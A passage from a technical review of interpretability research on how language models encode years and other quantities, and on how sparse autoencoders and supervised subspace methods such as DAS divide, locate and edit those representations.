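Such a curve can be easy to mistake for a straight line. If σ is half the range of years, then by the formulas above the first component holds only 45% of the variance, yet a linear probe on that component alone predicts the year with an R² of 0.95. Adding the third component raises R² to 0.99. This may be why Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probes did about as well as their MLP probes.

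Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on vectors trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia. Pairs of components for the years from 1700 to 2020 traced the predicted curves. The curves had kinks at the two world wars, which have so many articles that they break the symmetry. The hidden states for written years in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, formed a similar curve, but years with the same last digit or last two digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, also had similar hidden states. The theory explains the curve but not this digit pattern, which Karkada and colleagues attribute to Gemma's tokenizer splitting years into single digits.

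The only names in the study are those of the 48 contiguous American states. If the names of two states appear together less often the farther apart the states are, the main components should vary slowly across the map. They roughly do in both the word vectors and Gemma. This support is qualitative, because the researchers set the two constants of their model by eye. They also left out Gemma's largest component, which separated two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the rest.

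The theory also suggests how a name could acquire a date without a written year nearby. When Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of one month with another, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Other words also vary with the season, as "ski" tends to appear near "December" and "beach" near "August". If thousands of words share such a pattern, deleting the 144 entries for pairs of months hardly weakens it. By the same reasoning, "Cleopatra" could get a rough date from appearing near "Ptolemy" and "Caesar". Co-occurrence counts seem unlikely to supply an exact year, and Barenholtz found that averaged word vectors reveal little about the order of people within a century.

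### Distance along a curve

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, suggest why a curved representation of years might be useful to a model. Each layer reads the hidden state through linear maps. If the years lie on a straight line, a linear map can read only a quantity that rises or falls steadily with the year. To detect the 1960s, a layer needs a function that is high in that decade and low on both sides. If the hidden state also has a direction for the square of the year, a linear map can read any quadratic function of the year, including one with this shape.

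Their main theorem relates distance along the curve to distance between the years themselves. Take hidden states scaled to length one, and suppose that for nearby years a distance d apart, the cosine similarity is a smooth function g(d²). The squared distance between the two states is then

2 − 2·g(d²) ≈ −2·g′(0)·d²

because g(0) = 1. Each small step along the curve therefore has a length of √(−2g′(0))·d. Adding up the steps gives a path whose length is proportional to the number of years it covers, however much it bends.

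Modell and colleagues tested this on twentieth-century years in GPT-2 small, which has a single token for each year. They used a sparse autoencoder to isolate the part of the hidden state that represents years, then measured distances along the curve the years form by moving from neighbour to neighbour. The years were almost perfectly in order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but unevenly spaced. The scale log(2019 − year), which counts back from GPT-2's release in 2019, fitted much better than even spacing, and distances on it had a correlation of 0.99 with those along the curve. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

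This spacing conflicts with the exact symmetry that Karkada and colleagues assume, which would put neighbouring years equally far apart throughout. The symmetry is probably a useful approximation that fails where the text covers some years much more than others. Modell and colleagues chose the logarithmic scale after the even one failed, so the logarithmic scale still needs to be tested on other models. Their method also cannot rule out a digit code, because the digits could be stored in parts of the hidden state that the autoencoder step removed.

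Other studies find similar shapes. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) fitted candidate shapes to several kinds of time expression. Ordered quantities matched line-like shapes and cyclic ones matched loops in every model family it examined. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that representations of ages and temperatures form curves in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved a hidden state gradually from the average for one value to the average for the next, the output probabilities also changed gradually. However, their prompts include the value, so the model does not have to recall it.

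### Comparing two years

A model that compares two dates needs only their order, so a rough scale should be enough. Early evidence on written years showed that an ordered layout does not prove that the model uses the order. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model has to supply the last two digits, which should be above 32. On average, it gave later years a total probability 81.7 percentage points higher than the rest.

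The researchers traced this behaviour to a few attention heads, which copy the "32" to the end of the sentence, and to the MLPs of the last four layers, which raise the scores of larger numbers. The hidden states that these MLPs receive are ordered by year when plotted on their first two principal components. But removing those two components hardly changed the answers, and erasing linearly readable information about the year from the heads' output reduced the gap only from 81.7 to 64.7 points.

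Hanna and colleagues think the MLPs may work as a lookup table, in which each starting year raises the scores of the years that GPT-2 has learned to place after it. The heads' output fits this, because it points to the token "32" more strongly than to any other, and a table needs only the year's identity, not its position on a scale. GPT-2 also uses the mechanism where it gives wrong answers. When a prompt gives the year a war ended and calls for the year it started, the model still scores later years higher.

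There is somewhat better evidence that the scale matters for recalled years. El-Shangiti and colleagues could flip answers about who was born first by pushing a person's hidden state along a birth-year component. The push failed in later layers, probably because attention had already moved the needed information away from the name. They also trained a probe on the hidden state of the question's last token, and it predicted the answers to comparisons of birth and death years almost perfectly. This adds little to the evidence, since the model is about to write "Yes" or "No" from that hidden state.

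The models' comparisons were unreliable. El-Shangiti and colleagues used only people whose birth years Llama 3 8B could recall correctly, but it got only 75.6% of the comparisons right with the best wording and 50% with the worst. Qwen2.5 7B got at most 58.1% right with any wording, so a flipped answer from that model is weak evidence of how it compares dates. Even so, Llama's errors suggest that it doesn't simply recall both years in full and compare their digits.

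### Where the exact year comes from

A model needs every digit to name a birth year, and a rough scale is not precise enough to provide them. El-Shangiti and colleagues predicted birth years from five components of the name's hidden state, with an R² above 0.8. At 0.8, the typical error is 45% of the years' standard deviation, or 45 years if the standard deviation is a century. Llama 3 8B had named all of these years correctly, so it must store the exact year elsewhere in the hidden state or retrieve it in a later step.

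Two studies of other quantities suggest a later step. The periodic code that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B begins to appear on the last token at around layer 15, where the model combines the two numbers to calculate. The study did not test whether the code is already present at the word "August".

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked models to count identical items, so that no token in the text states the total. In six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, linear probes could read the count at every depth tested. Shifting the count along the probe's direction on the last token almost never changed the answer, but shifting it on the items in the middle layers changed the answer in three of the models.

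The model instead outputs the answer through a separate subspace, where the answer appears over a few late layers. This happens at nearly the same depth when the model copies or retrieves a number from the prompt. Dai and Fan did not test recalled facts, but if the model outputs birth years this way too, their digits could form late even though it encodes a rough date at the name much earlier.

No published study seems to have fitted digit or periodic probes to the names of people or places, or traced a recalled year from the name to the digits the model writes. The closest is *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025), which fits lines and spirals to the hidden states on the names of chemical elements. It then replaces the hidden state on one element's name with the one the fitted shape predicts, and checks which atomic number the model gives. Its spirals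 follow the groups and periods of the periodic table, so they do not test for base-10 digits.

### Following a year from the name to the digits

A direct test would use people whose birth years the model can state, in prompts that contain no digits. Researchers would fit probes for the rough year, for each digit and for waves of several periods, using the hidden states on the name, on the last token of the prompt and on each part of the answer as the model writes it. The digit probes could follow the design in *States Hidden in Hidden States* (2024), which uses a separate ten-way probe for each digit of arithmetic results that the model has not written. The paper probes only the hidden states on operators, such as plus signs, to keep the digits of the given numbers out of the readings.

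The last digit matters most because a probe can read the 6 in 1968 from a rough date in the 1960s, but not the 8. Researchers should also leave out whole decades when they fit the probe. If the model places years along a smooth curve, nothing links 1968 to other years ending in 8, such as 1948 and 1958, so a probe fitted to other decades should get about 10% of the last digits right in the 1960s, which is the chance rate. The probe should do much better if the model uses a digit code or a component that repeats every 10 years.

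Researchers could also test probes fitted to written numbers on names, as Levy and Geva did with number words. Success would show that names and numerals share a code, but failure would be harder to interpret because the model could have the same kind of code along different directions, as Gemma 4 12B does for text and images.

An interchange intervention would then show whether the model uses the digit. Suppose the model gives 1902 for one person and 1947 for another. If it uses the digit, replacing the last-digit subspace on the first name with the second name's should change the first answer from 1902 to 1907. The edit would have to cover several layers, because *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) finds that a model can retrieve the same fact through different sets of layers. If the edit missed one of these sets, the model could still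 answer 1902.

Llama 3.1 8B writes 1968 as "196" and then "8", so it does not need the last digit until "196" is already in the text. Researchers could block attention to the name at that point and check whether the model still writes the 8. The possible results would mean different things:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The probe reads the last digit on the name, and replacing it changes only that digit of the answer | The evidence from written numbers carries over to recalled years |
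| The probe reads the last digit on the name, but replacing it changes nothing | The name carries the digit, but the answer comes by another route |
| The name shows only a rough date, and the last digit appears at the end of the prompt | The model builds the digits when it prepares to answer |
| The last digit appears only after "196", and blocking attention to the name prevents it | The model retrieves the last digit separately while it writes |

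The findings on months and counts make the third result the most likely, but neither study used names of people or places.

Asking for years in another calendar would help separate a model's representation of a year from its representation of the digits. In the Japanese calendar, which counts years within each emperor's reign, 1968 is Shōwa 43. If the name comes before the prompt specifies a calendar, the hidden state at the name is the same for both calendars, and any digits of 43 must form later. However, it is difficult to get models to use the Japanese calendar. *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?* (2025) reports that Japanese models often answer with the Gregorian year even after three examples in the Japanese calendar.

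Researchers should run the same test on latitudes. If they find the last digits of birth years on people's names but not the last digits of latitudes on city names, recall alone cannot explain the difference, because the model recalls both. A more likely explanation would be that text often states birth years but rarely states latitudes.

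## How sparse autoencoders divide a quantity among latents

To probe for a recalled birth year, researchers first have to guess how the model encodes it, for example as a last digit or as a wave that repeats every ten years. They can instead train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the model's activations from ordinary text and then look for latents that respond to years. But each latent has only one direction, and most of the candidate encodings need more than one dimension, so an SAE has to divide such a quantity among several latents. How it does so depends on the SAE's training objective as well as on the model.

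### What each encoding costs

An SAE with N latents rebuilds a hidden state h as

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_N·d_N

where d_j is the direction of latent j, with length one, z_j ≥ 0 is its activation, and b is a constant vector. In the simplest design, an encoder with weights e_j and a constant c_j computes each activation as

z_j = max(0, e_j·h + c_j)

Training minimises the average over many tokens of

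‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_N)

The squared length measures the reconstruction error. The sum is a penalty that keeps most activations at zero, and λ sets its strength. Some other designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

Suppose the hidden state contains only a number from 0 to 999. If the number lies along a magnitude direction, one latent is enough, with b at the position of 0. Its activation equals the number, so it is active on every number above 0 and its average activation is 499.5. Two latents that point in opposite directions from the middle of the scale also rebuild every number, but their combined activation averages only 250. The penalty is therefore lower for the pair, so the SAE learns the pair. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) uses this to explain the opposite pairs of frequently active latents found in real SAEs, which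 it attributes to the objective when data lie on a single line.

For a digit code with circles of radius 1, the SAE needs ten latents per circle, one pointing at each digit. Three circles need 30 latents, and three are active at a time. For 375, the active latents are those for a 3 in the hundreds place, a 7 in the tens place and a 5 in the units place. The reconstruction is exact because only ten points on each circle occur.

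On a smooth circle, such as the one of period 100, the points lie much closer together. If N evenly spaced latents cover the circle and one is active at a time, the worst case is a point halfway between two latents, at an angle of π/N from each. The best activation is then cos(π/N), which leaves a squared error of

sin²(π/N)

The worst-case squared error is 9.5% of the squared radius for 10 latents and 2.4% for 20. If ten latents point at the multiples of 10 on a circle with period 100, then 375 is a worst case because it lies at 270 degrees, halfway between the latents at 252 and 288 degrees. On a tens-digit circle, 375 lies at 252 degrees, so the same ten latents reconstruct it exactly.

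| What the hidden state contains | Latents | Active at a time | Worst squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude direction | 1 or 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Three digit circles | 30 | 3 | 0 |
| Circle of period 100 | 10 | 1 | 9.5% |
| Circle of period 100 | 20 | 1 | 2.4% |
| Circle of period 100 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

The table's last row matters for interpreting real latents because an SAE can learn latents for last digits from a periodic code as well as from a digit code. The last digit determines a number's position on all three short-period circles, so one latent per last digit can rebuild all three positions. A place code takes about one latent per unit, because each unit already responds to only part of the scale.

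The SAE can also use fewer or more latents than this. Six latents, two per circle, can rebuild the digit code if b shifts each circle so that both activations stay positive. Their activations then add up to 6 on average. The sum falls to 3 with 30 latents, and to √3, about 1.73, with a separate latent for each of the 1,000 numbers. Dorrell shows that very wide dictionaries continue this splitting until each ray (a distinct direction in the data) has its own latent.

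A sparse autoencoder can split even a magnitude direction into latents that each respond to a limited range of numbers. Suppose all numbers share a component of length c that other tokens lack, perpendicular to the magnitude direction, and 375 lies a distance c along that direction. Rebuilding 375 from one latent for the shared component and one for magnitude incurs an activation penalty of 2c, while a single latent pointing straight at 375 incurs only 1.41c. Such limited-range latents therefore don't prove that the numbers lie on a curve.

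A smaller dictionary can learn latents for individual digits. Dorrell derives a condition that latents must meet at an optimum, and independent or mutually exclusive latents meet it easily. Digit latents are mutually exclusive within a position and, for evenly distributed numbers, independent between positions. The same condition rules out a latent that turns on only when another is active. A latent for "tens digit 7" therefore could not coexist with one for "any number", so an SAE may lack a latent for numbers in general even if the model has a direction for them.

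A single latent can represent the whole quantity only if the quantity lies along a line through b, and even then the sparsity penalty may split the line between two latents, one for each half. A latent can represent one digit value if the relevant part of the hidden state takes only ten positions. If the quantity lies along a smooth curve, a latent can represent only a range of values.

### Circles found by clustering latents

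Engels and colleagues started the search for quantities that an SAE has divided among latents. They look for irreducible features, which no rotation and shift can split into parts that are independent or never active together. Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to meeting them. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between two parts of the feature over all rotations, so it is zero if some rotation makes the parts independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a thin band around a line or plane. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

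An SAE with only two latents for a circle would need both active on nearly every point, which the sparsity penalty discourages. It should therefore learn many latents in the same plane, with similar directions. Small SAEs trained on a synthetic circle behaved as expected. With two latents, both were active on every point, while with ten, the latents spread around the circle and only some were active at a time. The ten directions are not unique, since rotating them all together would work as well.

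Engels and colleagues looked for such groups in language models by clustering latents by the cosine similarity of their directions, then rebuilding the hidden states from one cluster at a time and checking for irreducible shapes. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, they sorted about 25,000 latents into 1,000 clusters. Three clusters, one each for the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century, showed their items in order around a circle. All three ranked among the top 28 clusters on the two indices combined. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components because the first reflected how strongly the feature was active, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

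In Mistral 7B, they again found the weekdays and months, with words such as "winter" between December and January. They inspected about 2,000 of roughly 2,700 clusters and found no other obvious case. Their method may have missed some, because it linked latents only if their cosine similarity was at least 0.5. It would link neighbouring latents on a digit circle, which have a cosine of 0.81, but not last-digit latents learned from equal circles of periods 2, 5 and 10, because no two have a cosine above 0.17.

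To test whether the models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them questions such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the starting day to another point on its circle and set the rest of that token's hidden state to its average over all the questions. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole hidden state, especially for weekdays. When they tested points inside and outside the circle in Mistral 7B, the angle determined which starting day the model used.

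The plane found by clustering SAE latents also worked for these edits. Each edit's score is the logit of the original answer minus that of the intended one, so lower is better. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the SAE's plane scored −2.01 and a supervised circular probe scored −2.58. In layer 6, the SAE's plane still scored −2.32, while the probe from layer 8 scored 0.03. This suggests that a group of latents can define a subspace that works across layers, even when no single latent represents the weekday.

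GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, so having a circle does not guarantee that a model can calculate with it. The successful edits in the other models changed the hidden state on the starting day or month, which shows that later layers read the start from the circle. They don't show that these models rotate the circle to reach an answer, because a model could instead convert the start to a number and add, as Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B.

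### How a curve can absorb latents

More latents give a finer covering of a curve, but the benefit shrinks quickly. Suppose that an SAE rebuilds every point on a circle of radius 1 exactly, from the two nearest of N evenly spaced latents. Their activations then add up on average to

tan(π/N) / (π/N)

This is 1.27 for 4 latents, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24, and it cannot fall below 1. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs of these three sizes on a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as the SAEs grew. They worry that a large SAE might use its latents for such small gains instead of learning rarer features.

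They treat training as a problem of allocation. Feature i occurs on a share pᵢ of tokens and receives nᵢ of the N latents, and the SAE minimises

Σᵢ pᵢ·L(nᵢ)  with  Σᵢ nᵢ = N

where L(n) is the loss on a feature that has n latents. They assume that pᵢ falls as i^−(1+α) when the features are ranked by frequency, and that L(n) falls as n^−β. If β is larger than α, curves soon stop benefiting from more latents, and the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, that number grows only as

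N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, ten times as many latents would cover only five times as many features. A single common curve can take most of an SAE's latents. In a simulation where the most frequent feature was a curve and every other feature needed one latent, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features, so the curve must have taken about 97 million latents.

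Whether real SAEs behave like this depends mainly on the shape of the features. On hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, where every point has the same length, β was only about 0.05. But when the points also varied in length, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. A circle would then use four latents, one for each direction along its two axes. Michaud and colleagues consider varying length more realistic, and it fits the cones in GPT-2.

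The levelling off is probably a limit of the encoder, since Dorrell's result about rays does not depend on length. The latent for a tens digit of 7 shows why. If p is the hidden state's position along the latent's direction, the encoder can compute

z = max(0, 5.24·p − 4.24)

On a circle of radius 1, the digit 7 has p = 1 and an activation of 1, while 6 and 8 have p = 0.81 and an activation of zero. If the radius doubles, 6 and 8 reach p = 1.62 and their activation rises to 4.24. Adding latents doesn't help, because a fixed threshold can't isolate a narrow range of angles at every radius. An encoder without this limit might keep dividing the curve.

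Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of absorption in Gemma Scope, Google's collection of open SAEs. Latents that cover one curve very finely should have neighbours pointing in almost the same direction, but few latents in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B did. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour above a cosine of 0.97. In the one they examined, those neighbours were never active, and many of the latents that did activate responded to single digits or letters. This makes it unlikely that curves absorb most of the dictionary. Curves could still be divided among a moderate number of latents, since even 24 latents spaced evenly around a circle have a cosine of only 0.966 between neighbours.

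The frequencies are harder to interpret. Michaud and colleagues estimate α at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often Gemma Scope's latents are active, using slopes of −0.57 to −0.74. But their model defines the slope as −(1+α), so these slopes would make α negative and rule out the harmful case. Neither estimate is reliable if one feature can have many latents, and the paper leaves the question open.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

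Bhalla and colleagues ask how SAEs divide the curves in a language model. They assume that each hidden state is a sum of points on a few curves or surfaces, one for each quantity present. An SAE captures a curve if a small, fixed group of latents can rebuild every point on it. The group should be no larger than the number of dimensions the curve occupies. The paper's theorem guarantees capture under ideal conditions. Two of these are that k latents span the subspace of a curve in k dimensions, and that no two latents in the dictionary have a cosine similarity of 1/(2k − 1) or more. For a circle the limit is 1/3, so ten latents spaced around it are far too similar.

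Without capture, the latents divide the curve in one of two ways. In shattering, separate latents cover separate stretches and are rarely active together. In dilution, several latents are active at each point and the active set changes gradually along the curve, so many redundant latents together represent it. The ten latents for one digit of a digit code are a clear example of shattering. Six latents for all three digit circles would be capture, although none of them would represent a particular digit.

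In a synthetic test, Bhalla and colleagues placed 48 shapes, such as circles, helices and spheres, in a 128-dimensional space and added four of them at a time. They then trained SAEs with limits ranging from 3 to 25 active latents. A low limit shattered the shapes, an intermediate limit allowed capture, and a high limit led to dilution.

They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents and 500 million tokens of text. The types differ mainly in how they keep activations sparse:

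| Type | How it limits activity |
|---|---|
| Standard | Penalises the sum of activations |
| JumpReLU | Sets activations below a learned threshold to zero |
| TopK | Keeps the k largest activations on each token |
| BatchTopK | Applies the limit across a batch of tokens |
| Matryoshka | Also trains nested groups of latents of increasing size |

For each quantity, including ages, temperatures, weekdays and years, Bhalla and colleagues added latents one by one, each time choosing the one that explained most of the remaining variance. On average across the SAEs and quantities, the reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the curve occupies. Under capture, it would have been nearly complete after a handful of latents. Individual latents rebuilt short, almost straight pieces of the curve, like the ten character-count latents in Claude 3.5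 Haiku. They conclude that current SAEs mostly dilute curves, spreading each one across many latents.

An SAE that reconstructs hidden states well must preserve their geometry in its latents taken together, and a comparison between SAEs supports this. Latents from different SAEs matched poorly by direction and by their activity on random text, but their activity matched closely on inputs from a single curve. Different SAEs seem to divide the same curve in different ways.

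This reply is convincing for quantities that make up a large part of the hidden state. It is weaker for small components, because an SAE only had to explain more than 85% of the variance to be included in the main experiments. If the circle for a last digit accounted for 1% of the variance, an SAE could lose almost all of it with little effect on that score. A good overall reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an SAE has kept every quantity the model uses.

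### Latents for a year's last digit and decade

The years gave the clearest result on digits. Bhalla and colleagues used 199 prompts, each stating a date in a different year, and plotted the ten most relevant latents of each SAE against the year. In most SAEs, some latents were active every ten years, on years with the same last digit. Others carried information about the decade. So an SAE trained without labels can divide a year roughly the way decimal notation does.

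The last-digit latents may reflect only the tokenizer. Llama 3.1 8B's tokenizer splits 1987 into "198" and "7", and the hidden states came from the last token of each prompt, which seems to have been the end of the year. A latent that is active on 1967, 1977 and 1987 could therefore respond to the token "7" alone. The decade latents are more informative because the last token does not contain the decade. GPT-2 small has a single token for each twentieth-century year, and Engels and colleagues found a cluster in that model that showed the years in order around a circle. The tokenizer could explain why the results for the two models differ, but the models and methods also differ in other ways.

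Three-digit numbers would be a better test because Llama 3.1 8B represents each as a single token. If the same latent were active on 307, 317 and 327, the model would have had to learn that they all end in 7. The latent could still come from either a digit code or a periodic code.

The decade latents could help distinguish the encodings. A latent for the tens digit 6 should be equally active from 1960 to 1969, stop abruptly at 1970 and become active again a century later. A latent from a smooth circle of period 100 should also become active again after a century, but fade gradually at the edges of the decade. A latent from a curve that follows the year itself should not become active again. Bhalla and colleagues describe smooth, overlapping responses, which sounds more like a curve, but they do not measure the change at decade boundaries.

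### Grouping latents by when they are active

Since no single latent shows the whole curve, researchers have to work out which latents belong together. Similar directions are an unreliable guide, because latents at opposite ends of a curve can point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues use activity instead. They set sᵢ to 1 when latent i is active and to −1 when it is not, then fit an Ising model, which physicists developed for interacting magnets:

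p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ·sᵢ·sⱼ + Σ hᵢ·sᵢ)

where the first sum runs over all pairs of latents. The field hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to be active together once the model has accounted for all the others, and negative if they exclude each other. It is zero if the other latents fully explain any link between them.

The signs of the couplings show how the SAE has divided a curve. In a captured curve, almost all couplings are positive, because the same latents are active together along the whole curve. Shattering makes the couplings negative, and dilution produces a mix of positive and negative ones. For evenly distributed numbers in a digit code, the ten latents for one position would exclude one another, while latents for different positions would have couplings of zero. The method would therefore find three groups of ten latents,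 one for each position.

In a small test with three latents each for colours, weekdays and temperatures, the Ising couplings separated the groups clearly. A simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, also worked, but cosine similarity did not separate the groups clearly. Applied to a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without labels, as well as a group that tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

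The method works best where the groups are already clear. In the synthetic test, the groups were clearest when the SAE allowed about 8 to 16 active latents, and they split up at higher limits. Dilution, which seems to be the usual case in Llama 3.1 8B, produces mixed couplings and no well-defined groups. Latents that respond to several quantities make the groups even less distinct. Bhalla and colleagues therefore regard grouping after training as a workaround.

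### Steering with one latent

Researchers often steer a model by adding a latent's direction to the hidden state. This suits a magnitude direction but not a smooth circle. If a point is on a circle of radius 1 and the target latent is a quarter turn away, adding the latent's direction with strength 1 turns the point by only 45 degrees and moves it out to a radius of 1.41. Strength 5 turns it by 79 degrees and moves it out to a radius of 5.1. No strength completes the quarter turn, and stronger edits push the hidden state further from anything the model normally produces.

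With digit latents, the edit has to remove the old value as well as add the new one. If d₇ and d₂ are the latents for those digits in the tens place, then

h′ = h − d₇ + d₂

changes the stored 375 to 325 exactly. On a curve divided by dilution, a small change in the number requires coordinated changes to many latents. This may be why steering with single latents is often weak or brittle, as Bhalla and colleagues suggest. But they did not compare their own smooth edits along these curves with steering by single latents. The weekday edits in Mistral 7B give some support, since the plane from a whole cluster of latents was enough to change the day.

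A more direct solution is to train groups from the start. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) replaces single latents with blocks of several directions and limits the number of active blocks. The coordinates within a block can be positive or negative, so one block of two directions can rebuild any circle exactly, and a change in the value rotates the two coordinates. On synthetic mixtures of known shapes, single blocks recovered 93 to 97% of the variance of the shapes they matched, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. This score measures how fully one unit contains a shape, so the TopK SAE may have represented the rest in other latents. The tests on real activations covered only image models, where most of the recovered concepts had two to four dimensions.

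## Sparse latents compared with supervised subspaces

Splitting a quantity among latents need not make it harder to edit. If each value of the tens digit has its own latent, replacing the latent for 7 with the latent for 2 is enough to change 375 to 325. The difficulty is finding all ten latents. If a researcher finds only nine, the edit works for 72 of the 90 possible digit changes, or 80%. DAS avoids this problem because it learns the digit's plane directly from the model's answers. A practical comparison of latents and supervised subspaces therefore tests how well researchers can locate and change a variable with each.

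### The carry in 17 + 25

*MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark) compares such methods on the same models and prompts. In one of its two tracks, researchers start with a step-by-step account of how a model might solve a task, choose one variable from that account, and try to find the part of the hidden state that holds it.

For two-digit sums, the proposed algorithm is the column addition taught in school, and the variable is the carry. Copying the carry from 30 + 47, where it is 0, into 17 + 25, where it is 1, should change the answer from 42 to 32.

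Mueller and colleagues test five ways of choosing what to replace. DAS learns 16 directions from the model's answers. Three other methods start from ready-made units: single entries of the hidden state (called "neurons" in the benchmark), principal components, or SAE latents from the public collections Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. For each of these three, the researchers train a mask to select the units whose replacement gives the predicted answers. All four methods therefore learn from answers, but only DAS learns its directions from them. The fifth method replaces the whole hidden state.

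These are the interchange intervention accuracies in the best layer, in per cent, for the carry and for a second variable, the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question:

| What the edit replaces | Carry, Llama 3.1 8B | Carry, Gemma 2 2B | Position, Llama 3.1 8B | Position, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 65 | 35 | 84 | 88 |
| Selected entries | 58 | 43 | 82 | 80 |
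| Selected principal components | 56 | 44 | 83 | 81 |
| Selected SAE latents | 55 | 44 | 67 | 70 |
| Whole hidden state | 45 | 35 | 72 | 74 |

DAS does not score highest on the carry in Gemma, but Mueller and colleagues consider all the Gemma carry results to be at chance, so the ranking of the methods there means little. Gemma splits numbers into single digits and gets only 65% of the additions right, compared with 96% for Llama.

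The Llama scores for the carry are also weaker evidence than they appear. Half of the test pairs differ in the carry but share much else, such as 17 + 75 and 11 + 71. Copying the carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 92 to 82, but 82 is also the answer to the second sum, so an edit that copies the whole answer passes too. The other half are random pairs, and in about half of those both sums have the same carry, so an edit that does nothing passes.

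DAS failed completely on the random pairs, so Mueller and colleagues suspect that it mainly found the tens digit of the answer. They suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or that it may lie in a nonlinear space. The first possibility fits what Feucht and colleagues found in the same Llama model, which adds with periodic components and so needs no carry. If there is no carry variable, the ten-point gap between DAS and the SAE is weak evidence of how well either would find a variable that exists.

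Even a genuine carry would be only an indirect test of the theory of fragmented quantities, because a carry has two values and so needs only one direction, which a single latent could represent.

### The position of the right answer

The questions are grade-school science questions from ARC Easy, and the position of the right answer runs from 1 to 4. On the proposed account, the model first works out which option is right and then looks up the letter next to it. If the right answer is the second option in one prompt and the third in another, copying only the position from the second prompt into the first should make the model answer with the letter of the first prompt's third option, whatever letter the second prompt uses there.

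For this variable, the SAE has the lowest scores in the table, below even replacing the whole hidden state. It scores 16 points below the principal components in Llama and 11 points below them in Gemma. On a smaller set of questions about the colours of objects, the SAE scores 65% in both models, while DAS scores 91% in Llama and 93% in Gemma. That set has only 110 training questions, which is little data for training the mask.

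Four latents could represent four values, so the theory of fragmented quantities does not predict such a large deficit. The latents might instead divide the positions by context, as some of Claude 3.5 Haiku's character-count latents specialise in wide lines. Position is also barely a quantity here, because the model has to identify the right option but does not need the order of the options. Four equidistant points would therefore work as well as a line.

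### Latitudes and birth years in RAVEL

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether they could change one attribute of an entity in Llama 2 7B without changing the rest. If an edit copies the continent from Tokyo to Paris, the model's answers should place Paris in Asia but still give French as the language spoken there. The questions covered cities, Nobel laureates and three other kinds of entity, and some of the attributes are quantities, including latitude, longitude, birth year and the year of the Nobel Prize.

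The table gives two scores for each method, measured on cities and laureates that the method had not seen. The first is the share of edits that change the chosen attribute to the intended value, and the second is the share of answers about other attributes that stay the same. Multi-task DAS trains for both goals, while ordinary DAS trains only for the first.

| Attribute | SAE latents | DAS | Multi-task DAS |
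|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude | 17.4 / 92.1 | 63.2 / 52.7 | 47.6 / 91.4 |
| Longitude | 21.2 / 93.3 | 56.6 / 50.3 | 46.0 / 93.1 |
| Continent | 15.2 / 82.5 | 86.4 / 67.3 | 69.2 / 92.1 |
| Language | 5.0 / 91.8 | 74.0 / 36.3 | 51.7 / 86.4 |
| Birth year | 0.7 / 80.1 | 2.3 / 72.7 | 2.0 / 85.2 |
| Award year | 0.7 / 79.8 | 5.0 / 57.1 | 4.0 / 83.6 |

On coordinates, the SAE and multi-task DAS disturb other attributes about equally little, but the SAE changes the latitude or longitude less than half as often. Fragmentation is probably not the main reason, since it should make the SAE do relatively worse on coordinates than on categories. The SAE does relatively better on coordinates, achieving 37% of multi-task DAS's success rate on latitude and 46% on longitude, compared with 22% on continent and 10% on language.

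These ratios somewhat exaggerate the SAE's weakness. For each method, Huang and colleagues report the setting with the highest average of the two scores. An edit that does nothing averages about 50, so a weak method scores best when it changes very little. Over all five kinds of thing, the SAE averages 48.6, slightly worse than doing nothing, while DAS averages 56.5 and multi-task DAS 60.1. On longitude, though, the SAE averages 57.3 and beats ordinary DAS, which averages 53.5 because it disturbs so much else.

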